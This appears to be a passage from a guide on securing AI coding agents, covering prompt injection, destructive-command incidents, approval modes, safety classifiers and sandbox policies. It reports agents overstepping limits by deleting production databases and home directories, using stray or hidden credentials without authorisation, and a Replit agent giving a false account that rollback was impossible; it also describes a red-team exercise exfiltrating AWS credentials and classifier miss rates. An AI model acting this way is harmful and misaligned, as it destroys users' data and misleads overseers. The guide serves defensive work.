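A risk assessment should cover everyone who can write text the agent reads, whether in issues, web pages, package documentation, MCP tool output or the project's own files. On a CI runner, the workflow should take instruction files from the project's main branch, not from the pull request under review, and remove hidden comments before the agent sees the text. Removing hidden comments stopped all the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed, but an attacker can put the same instructions in visible text.

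The secrets present in a run include everything the agent's processes can reach, even if the task doesn't need it. In the Bash shell, `compgen -e` lists the names of the environment variables without showing their values. Credential files in the home folder and any token saved by the checkout step also count. An agent on a CI runner usually has at least one secret, the API key for its model, unless another service holds that key for it.

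**Where can the agent send data?** The list of possible destinations includes public comments, commits and uploaded packages, as well as ordinary network addresses. If the agent is allowed to contact GitHub, an attacker may be able to receive data there.

The answers can differ a lot between two uses of the same agent.

| Use | Who can write what it reads | Secrets present | Where it can send data | Most useful change |
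|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer fixes a test in a private project | Colleagues, and the authors of packages and web pages it opens | Everything in the developer's account | Usually anywhere | Keep production credentials off the machine |
| An agent sorts issues in a public project | Anyone with a GitHub account | The model key and a GitHub token | Public comments | Remove the shell and accept only a label from a fixed list |
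| An agent reviews outside pull requests | Anyone with a GitHub account | The model key and a GitHub token | Public review comments | Restrict its tools and ignore instruction files from the pull request |

Adding one tool can change all three answers. Willison cites GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues and private repositories and create pull requests. A team should therefore ask the questions again whenever someone connects a new MCP server or installs a skill.

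## Judging the risk of destructive commands

Coding agents have deleted personal files, unsaved work, cloud storage and production databases (the ones a company's customers rely on) with no attacker involved. The requests behind these losses often sound harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, warns that instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide commands that destroy data.

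### Replit's production database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the agent from Replit, a platform for making apps through chat. The app used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

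The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr calls the answer a lie, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, which is enough to explain the false answer. After a deletion, it is better to ask the platform's staff what they can restore than to ask the agent.

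Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. The separate databases matter most, because Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation and SaaStr doubts that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### Two deleted home directories

In December 2025, a developer asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. The agent ran a forced deletion of three project folders and `~/`, shorthand for the user's home directory. The original Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, lists the desktop, documents, saved passwords and application data among the files at risk. The software company Docker writes that recovery failed because the disk had already cleared the freed space. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation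 Claude gave after reading the log. The log is good evidence of what the command was, but not of how `~/` got into it.

In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in a Mac home directory during another cleanup task. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes the setup as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model running in Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode. A second agent reviewing the work reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran a forced deletion on the real home directory. Shumer stopped the deletion partway through.

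OpenAI investigated "a handful" of similar reports. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the deletions mostly happened when Codex had full access, without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to point the `HOME` variable at a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This can happen when the new value applies to only one command and a later deletion command uses the old value.

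Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that, since August, Codex has checked the target of a deletion before running the command. This is a better fix than warning the model because it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own mistake.

### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the customer's side of the best-documented production case of 2026. Crane founded PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April, the Cursor editor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway.

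The agent found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the production volume. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and it also erased the volume's backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and started to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

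Crane wrote that account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway did later recover it, according to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. The two accounts disagree on two other points:

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had narrower access? | No; every token has full power over the account | Yes; tokens can cover one project or environment, but the setup page didn't make this obvious |
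| Did the backups survive? | No; Railway keeps them in the same volume | Yes; the request made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters |

Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but using one might not have saved the database. None of the tokens it lists is limited to managing domains, so a token for PocketOS's production project could presumably still have deleted the volume. Crane's complaint about backups is fair even though the data survived, because a customer can't plan a recovery using copies that only the vendor can see.

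The request was also dangerous when people made it. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a support thread that doesn't mention an agent, describes another customer deleting the wrong production volume in the same way eleven days earlier. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, while those made on the website could be undone within 48 hours. Railway extended the 48-hour window to API deletions after the PocketOS case.

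### Four recurring causes

A command can be correct for the directory or environment the agent assumes it is in and disastrous in the one it is actually in. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database when GPT-5.6 Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for. Such tests often empty a database before they start, which is harmless if the database is a throwaway copy.

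Files can also move during the task. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, lists a case from April 2026 in which Claude moved files into a subfolder and then deleted the parent folder, losing 1,500 files.

The two home directories were lost to cleanups that were broader than the task. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder and says it deleted about 700 GB from across the C: drive. Words like "unnecessary" and "old" leave the agent to choose what to delete, so a request that names the folders is safer. The agent can still add a wrong folder, as the December command did after naming the right ones.

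An agent that can't complete a step may try something more drastic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. It couldn't find machines with those names, so it chose three others, stopped their running processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

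*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a report by Railway customer johanstivenrengifo, describes a similar incident in which the request called for no changes. The customer asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and the agent replaced the database with an empty one and deleted the disk.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to interpreting instructions permissively, so that anything not clearly forbidden counts as allowed. System prompts that stress persistence can make it worse, so developers should be careful with instructions such as "keep going until it works" and say which problems should make the agent stop and report back.

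An agent may use a credential for something the user did not intend. At PocketOS, a mistake about staging led to the loss of a production volume because the token allowed the deletion. OpenAI reports a case without any deletion, in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running. When the job couldn't read its cloud files, the model searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine, which the user had not authorised. A file permission or saved login shows only that an action is possible, but agents sometimes treat it as authorisation.

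### What tests of current agents measure

OpenAI publishes a test of destructive actions, which it developed because its Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also added instructions to the Codex software. Scores on the test rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to a copy of the results on the website OwnYourAI.

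The July 2026 version gives the agent a difficult task in a working environment that contains user changes and data. One score measures whether the agent avoids overwriting them. The other also requires the agent to complete the task correctly.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
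| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of tasks, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra cautionary instructions, which it dropped for GPT-5.6. It doesn't state whether the GPT-5.5 score in this table was obtained with those instructions. The second column is a useful check on the first, because an agent that does nothing would avoid every overwrite. In 39% of cases, Sol left the user's data alone but failed the task.

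OpenAI planted the data where the agent was likely to damage it, so the 17% is not a rate for everyday work. The test also covers overwritten edits, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would delete a home directory or a cloud volume.

OpenAI's second method is closer to real use. It took sessions from its staff's coding work, had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them from the same point, and simulated the results of their commands. A monitoring model then rated the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and random guessing would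 give 50%.

OpenAI published these results on 9 July 2026, one day before Shumer's deletion. They were a useful warning about the direction of change, but customers couldn't use them to estimate how likely a deletion was. In both methods, OpenAI was also testing its own models, and newer models have come out since. Jha and colleagues list shared benchmarks for the security of AI-assisted programming among the field's open problems. A good benchmark for destructive commands would include misleading folder names, failed steps and stray credentials, and would report damage and completed tasks together.

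### Why collections of incidents cannot give a rate

Incident collections can't be used to calculate how often destructive commands occur, because they don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's statement that the `HOME` deletions happen "extremely rarely", but a handful of cases could be one in ten thousand sessions or one in a hundred million.

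The count of failures is unreliable too. The AI Incident Database normally includes only incidents already reported elsewhere, which favours people with an audience. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, while many developers who lose an afternoon's work probably start again without reporting the loss. Some people who collect incidents also have a reason to look for bad cases. For example, yurukusa's list appears on a page promoting a tool that blocks deletions.

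Entries can be wrong about the outcome as well. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. Incident reports are good for learning how deletions happen, and the four causes above are based on them, but ranking products by number of reports would mostly rank them by popularity.

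A team can use its own records to set a rough upper limit on the rate of destructive mistakes. If it has run *n* similar sessions without one, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 1,000 such sessions, the rate could still be as high as one in 333, which is far too high for an agent that can reach the only copy of a database.

### The value of a tested backup

Nobody knows the true rate, so it helps to work out how rare deletions would have to be before a backup stopped being worth its cost. All figures in this example are assumptions. A small company runs 10,000 agent sessions a year, and one in 100,000 deletes the production database, so it expects 0.1 deletions a year. A deletion costs $400,000 if the data is lost and $10,000 if a restore works. Regular test restores reduce the chance of a failed restore from 40% to 5%.

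With a tested backup, the average cost of a deletion is 0.95 × $10,000 + 0.05 × $400,000 = $29,500.

| | No backup | Untested backup | Tested backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of one deletion | $400,000 | $166,000 | $29,500 |
| Expected loss per year | $40,000 | $16,600 | $2,950 |
| Cost of the backup per year | $0 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Total per year | $40,000 | $17,600 | $5,950 |

The tested backup saves $370,500 per deletion, so at $3,000 a year it pays for itself if the company expects more than about 0.008 deletions a year, or one in 1.2 million sessions. Even if the assumed rate were twelve times too high, the backup would still be worth buying. The averages also understate its value to a company that can't survive losing $400,000 at once, because an expected loss of $40,000 a year doesn't reflect the risk of going out of business.

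### Protections against destruction

Approval prompts, sandboxes and narrower credentials can stop a destructive command before it runs. Four other measures either keep important data away from the agent or make a mistake reversible.

| Measure | Replit | Home directories | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate production from development | Would have prevented it | No effect | Staging was separate, but the token reached production |
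| Backup the agent can't delete | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Dry run | Helps if someone reads it | Would have listed the home directory | Would have shown a production volume |
| Delayed deletion | Helps only if it covers commands inside the database | Helps if files go to a recoverable folder | Would have allowed an immediate undo |

Production and development need separate databases and credentials, and the production credentials should not be on the machine where the agent works. Replit now gives a published app its own production database. Publishing still applies structural changes from the development database to the production database, so someone should check before each release whether those changes remove a table or column.

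**Backups should be somewhere the agent can't delete them.** If someone with every credential on the developer's machine could delete both the database and its backups, the backups need a separate account, ideally one that blocks deletions for a fixed period. Pushing commits to a remote repository before a large task protects the committed code, but not uncommitted edits or ignored files such as `.env`. A synced folder may copy a deletion to the cloud, so it needs a version history or a separate backup.

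A **dry run** lists what a command would change without changing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that Git would remove. For a database, the agent can count the rows that match a condition before deleting them. The output should show full paths and the database's host name, because a short name like `orders` may look the same in staging and production. Railway's staged changes similarly collect edits to a project so that a person can review them before they take effect. The PocketOS agent bypassed that review by calling the API directly, so a dry run is a reliable protection only if the service requires it.

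Railway's 48-hour deletion delay is long enough to catch a deletion that breaks a live service, because customers will notice within minutes. It may be too short for a rarely used archive deleted on a Friday evening. The delay covers whole volumes and projects, so a command that empties a table inside a running database still takes effect at once, and only a backup will bring the rows back.

Teams should practise recovery before they need it. In July 2026, a Railway user tried to recover data from a deleted volume still within its grace period. The volume attached, but every attempt to browse its files failed, according to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026). A useful drill restores the latest backup to a new database, checks that recent records are there and times the process. The agent can help write the script, but a person should confirm the result,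 as Lemkin's experience with Replit's agent showed.

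## Deciding which commands need approval

Approval rules apply before a command runs, unlike backups, which limit the damage after a bad one. Coding agents offer four basic approval arrangements, which developers can usually combine.

| Arrangement | Who or what decides | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every command | The developer, each time | Constant interruptions | The developer stops reading and approves something harmful |
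| Allow a fixed list | Rules that match the command's text | Writing and maintaining the rules | A rule permits more than its author meant |
| Let a second model judge | A classifier model | A short delay and some extra model use | The classifier misjudges what the user agreed to |
| Allow everything | Nobody | None, until something goes wrong | Only the agent's own judgement stands in the way of a mistake |

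### Asking every time

No major agent now asks for approval before every action. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. It doesn't ask before reading files in the project folder or running commands it recognises as read-only. In the database example, the agent could therefore read `.env` in Manual mode without asking.

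Codex used to have a stricter policy, `untrusted`, which required approval before any command that could change something. Crosley reports in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* that OpenAI removed it on 20 August 2026. The replacement, `on-request`, requires approval only for actions beyond the agent's sandbox, such as using the internet or editing a file outside the project. Vaughan (2026) suggests in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that teams who miss the old checkpoints add rules that prompt before particular commands, such as `git push`.

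Approval prompts take more time than they seem to. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and the developer spends ten seconds on each, the prompts take 33 minutes, and ten seconds is often too short to judge a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most command prompts show one raw line of text, while file edits and plans come with much more information. A developer who sees `python3 setup.py`, an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), may think it routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. That study examined 290 incident reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

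### Evidence of approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual requests, which is more suggestive of inattention, although people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

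Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

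The testers had little reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment. A developer with a production database at stake would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. Part of that fall could be because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

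*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. They may use agents more, but the result casts doubt on whether warning people about the risks will make them read prompts. The sample came from LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, so it doesn't represent developers in general.

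Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an action depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve actions only because they are tired. A "don't ask again" button does treat approval as a lasting preference, and in Claude Code the rule it saves can also contain a password.

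In a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that reducing the number of approval prompts helps only if the important ones remain.

### Fixed lists of commands

Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules, which match a tool or the text of a command. Deny rules apply in every mode. The coding agent from Snowflake, a data company, uses patterns for file edits and web addresses. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the agent can edit most files without asking, but by default it needs approval to edit `.env`, `package.json` and certain other files.

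Rules are fast, predictable and not subject to fatigue. They also suit unattended work. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses any action that would otherwise trigger an approval prompt, so an agent on a CI runner can do only what someone permitted in advance.

Lists fail mostly because people write them too broadly. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. (It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.)

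*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's list allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no protections. *Auto-review* recommends narrow rules for commands such as `cargo test`.

Writing good rules in advance is hard. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less unwanted behaviour than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model.

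Even a narrow rule has a technical weakness, since a check on a command's text can misjudge what the shell will actually do.

### Letting a second model judge

Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026, and more recent versions extend it to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Each action goes through up to three steps:

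1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. It sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because those would let commands skip the classifier.
2. It approves read-only actions and most edits in the project folder. The first time the agent's file tools read outside that folder, it asks the user.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands.

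The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out command output so that hostile text in a file can't influence the classifier directly. It also leaves out the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action seem justified. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

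By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, force pushes, and the irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session. It also blocks commands that print a working credential into the transcript. But it allows the agent to send credentials to the service they belong to and to read `.env`, so a password can still reach the model's provider.

Codex's Auto-review is narrower in scope. It examines only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Without Auto-review, a person would have had to review all 720 requests.

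Auto-review is optional, and OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, recommends that users start with the mode that asks them for approval. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer also receives relevant command output, which gives it more context but exposes it to any hostile text in that output.

### False alarms and misses

A classifier can block a harmless command (a false alarm) or let a harmful one run (a miss). Making it more cautious reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Anthropic's original design therefore used two stages. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower second check then reviewed the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

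| Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% | – |
| OpenAI, artificial cases of exceeding the request | 9.7% | – |
| OpenAI, real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |

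The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted. But it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, including the model it runs on.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force push, which can overwrite other people's work.

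Suppose an agent runs 200 commands a day and 1% of them are harmful. That is two harmful commands and 198 harmless ones. At a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier stops about 1.7 harmful commands a day, misses 0.3 and wrongly blocks 0.8 harmless ones. Over 100 working days, the totals are:

| Arrangement and share of harmful commands | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked |
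|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 1% harmful | 166 | 34 | 79 |
| Person who catches 13.6%, 1% harmful | 27 | 173 | Unknown |
| Everything allowed, 1% harmful | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Classifier, 0.1% harmful | 17 | 3 | 80 |

The last row is probably closer to ordinary work, since OpenAI's reviewer denied only seven of 10,000 actions. At that level, about four in five blocks are false alarms. A developer who notices this may start to override every block without reading it, which was also the problem with the prompts that the classifier replaced.

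Later adversarial testing, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises, found much higher miss rates than Anthropic's own tests.

Anthropic's other evidence favours auto mode but is hard to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In a commissioned test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The same test is more informative about Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate from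 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

### Allowing everything

Claude Code and Codex each have a mode that runs commands without stopping for approval, called `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code and Full Access in Codex. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in this mode. Even then, Claude Code applies deny rules and normally asks before it runs a deletion that it recognises as targeting the home directory or another critical folder. In Codex, Full Access turns off both the approvals and the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Most of the home-directory deletions that OpenAI investigated happened in Full Access.

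Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access. It can be sensible on a disposable machine with no secrets or important data, but it is a poor choice on a developer's everyday machine. OpenAI doesn't permit it in the internal configuration described in *Running Codex safely*.

### The case for and against human approval

The best argument for asking the user is that only they know what they meant. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies. No rule or classifier could determine that with certainty, but the user could have answered quickly. Approval also makes clear who accepted the risk, which matters if the command affects colleagues or customers.

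Critics reply that an approval from someone who didn't read the prompt provides neither benefit. It may make things worse by making an unexamined command look checked. The tester experiment supports them for long streams of routine prompts. It provides little evidence about a rare prompt before a production change, and Anthropic itself still recommends that people review those.

Critics also object that approval rules are part of the agent's own software. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. Claude Code's classifier follows an instruction such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software summarises a long conversation. A deny rule lasts longer, though it still depends on Claude Code recognising the command. Limits that the operating system enforces don't depend on the conversation or on Claude Code recognising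 the command.

Both sides can be right if people approve only a few commands and another safeguard handles the rest. Many developers seem to want this. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the answers they wanted agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

### Sorting commands

A developer can decide which commands deserve a prompt by asking three questions about each:

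1. Can I undo it with what I have now? Git can restore committed files, but not uncommitted edits or database rows.
2. How far does it reach? It may affect only the project folder, the whole machine, or systems that other people use.
3. Can it read, print or send a secret? This includes any program that loads `.env`.

A command can run without approval if it is easy to undo, stays in the project and touches no secret. Commands the agent never needs should be blocked, and all others should require approval. If a command runs a script, these criteria apply to everything the script does.

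| Command | Can the developer undo it? | Reach | Access to secrets | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | It changes nothing | Project folder | None | Allow |
| `rm -rf build` | Yes, if the next build recreates the folder | Project folder | None | Allow this exact command, not all deletions |
| `npm test` | Not if the tests empty a database | Whatever the tests connect to | Loads `.env` and may print it | Allow with a throwaway database and password; otherwise ask |
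| `git reset --hard` | No, it discards uncommitted edits | Project folder | None | Ask |
| `npm install new-package` | Not fully, because installation scripts may run at once | Whole machine and the internet | Scripts can read the developer's files | Ask |
| `git push` | Not once someone has copied the commits | Shared repository | Sends any secret in the commits | Ask, and scan the commits first |
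| `cat .env` | No, the output has already gone to the provider | The model's provider | Every secret in the file | Deny |
| `terraform destroy` | No, it removes running infrastructure | Possibly production | Uses cloud credentials | Deny; a person runs it if necessary |

In Claude Code, ask rules still produce a prompt in auto mode, so a developer can turn the three "ask" rows into rules and leave unlisted commands to the classifier. Codex can do something similar with rules that match the start of a command. The rule against `cat .env` needs a matching one for the agent's file-reading tool. Both rules together still won't stop a test from printing the password, so a secret that must stay out of the session shouldn't be in a file that programs run by the agent can read.

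## Setting up a sandbox for commands

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits while the program runs. Unlike an instruction or an approval rule, a sandbox doesn't depend on the model following instructions or on the agent's software recognising the command. A program has to open files through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which returns an error if the sandbox doesn't allow access. This happens whether the model made a mistake, followed hostile text or did exactly what the user asked.

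Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary work. One step in the prompt sent the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little reason for the model to refuse it or for a classifier to flag it. Denying commands access to the `.aws` folder, or blocking the outside address, would have prevented every theft.

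The sandbox's limits also apply to any program that a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Git, package managers and test runners inherit the limits of the Codex command that launched them. The tests that `npm test` runs therefore get no more access than any other sandboxed command.

### Four kinds of sandbox

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts individual processes. On macOS, an agent starts a command with a Seatbelt profile, a list of rules that the kernel enforces. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the machine, which can make most of the disk read-only and leave out the network. Landlock lets a program give up access to folders and network ports, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp and keeps Landlock as a fallback.

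A container gives programs their own file system and network settings but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts faster. A cloud machine moves the work off the developer's computer.

| Kind | What it shares with the developer's machine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on processes | The kernel, and every file the rules leave readable | Some tools stop working |
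| Container | The kernel, and any folders the developer connects to it | Someone has to build and update its image |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, and any connected folders | More memory and setup |
| Cloud machine | Nothing directly, though it receives a copy of the project | The code leaves the machine, and local services are out of reach |

This is only a rough order of strength. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) rates containers as weaker than microVMs, because code in a microVM would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host's kernel. It leaves open how Seatbelt compares, since that depends on the attack and on how well the rules are written. On a Mac, Docker containers also run inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share that machine's kernel rather than the Mac's.

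Startup time should rarely determine the choice of sandbox. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) tested a Linux sandbox of the same name, which they built from Landlock and seccomp. It added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command. In a new Docker container, the same command took roughly a quarter of a second, 44 times as long as in Sandlock. At 200 commands a day, starting a new container for each would add less than a minute, and a developer can instead keep one container running all day. Docker's effect on a busy program was larger. The database Redis ran at about 76% of its normal speed in Docker and at full speed in Sandlock.

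### Why both files and the network need limits

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. If a command can read an SSH key and contact any server, it can send the key away. If it can't use the network but can write anywhere, it can change a shell startup file or the agent's own settings. The next program that loads the changed file may run outside the sandbox, with full network access.

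Most agents can't use kernel rules alone to limit a command to named websites, because those rules filter by network address and port. Anthropic's Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from connecting directly to the internet and sends their traffic to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each host. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it checks only where data is going.

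### One policy, line by line

The policy below is for the project with the order database. It allows writing only in the project and temporary folders, blocks access to two folders of keys, and allows connections to one host. Its format comes from OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes a beta feature of Codex.

```toml
default_permissions = "orders"

[permissions.orders]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.orders.filesystem]
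"~/.ssh" = "deny"
"~/.aws" = "deny"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.orders.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.orders.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.orders.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

- `default_permissions` selects the policy, and `extends` bases it on Codex's built-in `:workspace` profile. That profile allows writing in the project and in temporary folders, but keeps the project's `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only. A command therefore can't add a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically) or loosen Codex's settings for the project.
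- The `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws` lines block reading as well as writing. Other files in the home folder stay readable, including an npm token in `.npmrc`. A stricter policy denies `:root`, the whole disk, and then allows `:minimal`, the paths that common tools need. The developer may have to add other tools by hand.
- `"**/*.env"` blocks `.env` files throughout the project, but the pattern doesn't match `.env.local`. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and `glob_scan_max_depth` limits how deep it looks. A `.env` file below that depth stays readable.
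- The last two groups turn on the network and allow only npm's package registry. Without the list of domains, `enabled = true` would open the whole internet. Codex contacts its model from outside this sandbox, so the list doesn't need OpenAI's address.

Four of the six commands below also appeared in the table of approval decisions.

| Command | What happens in the sandbox |
|---|---|
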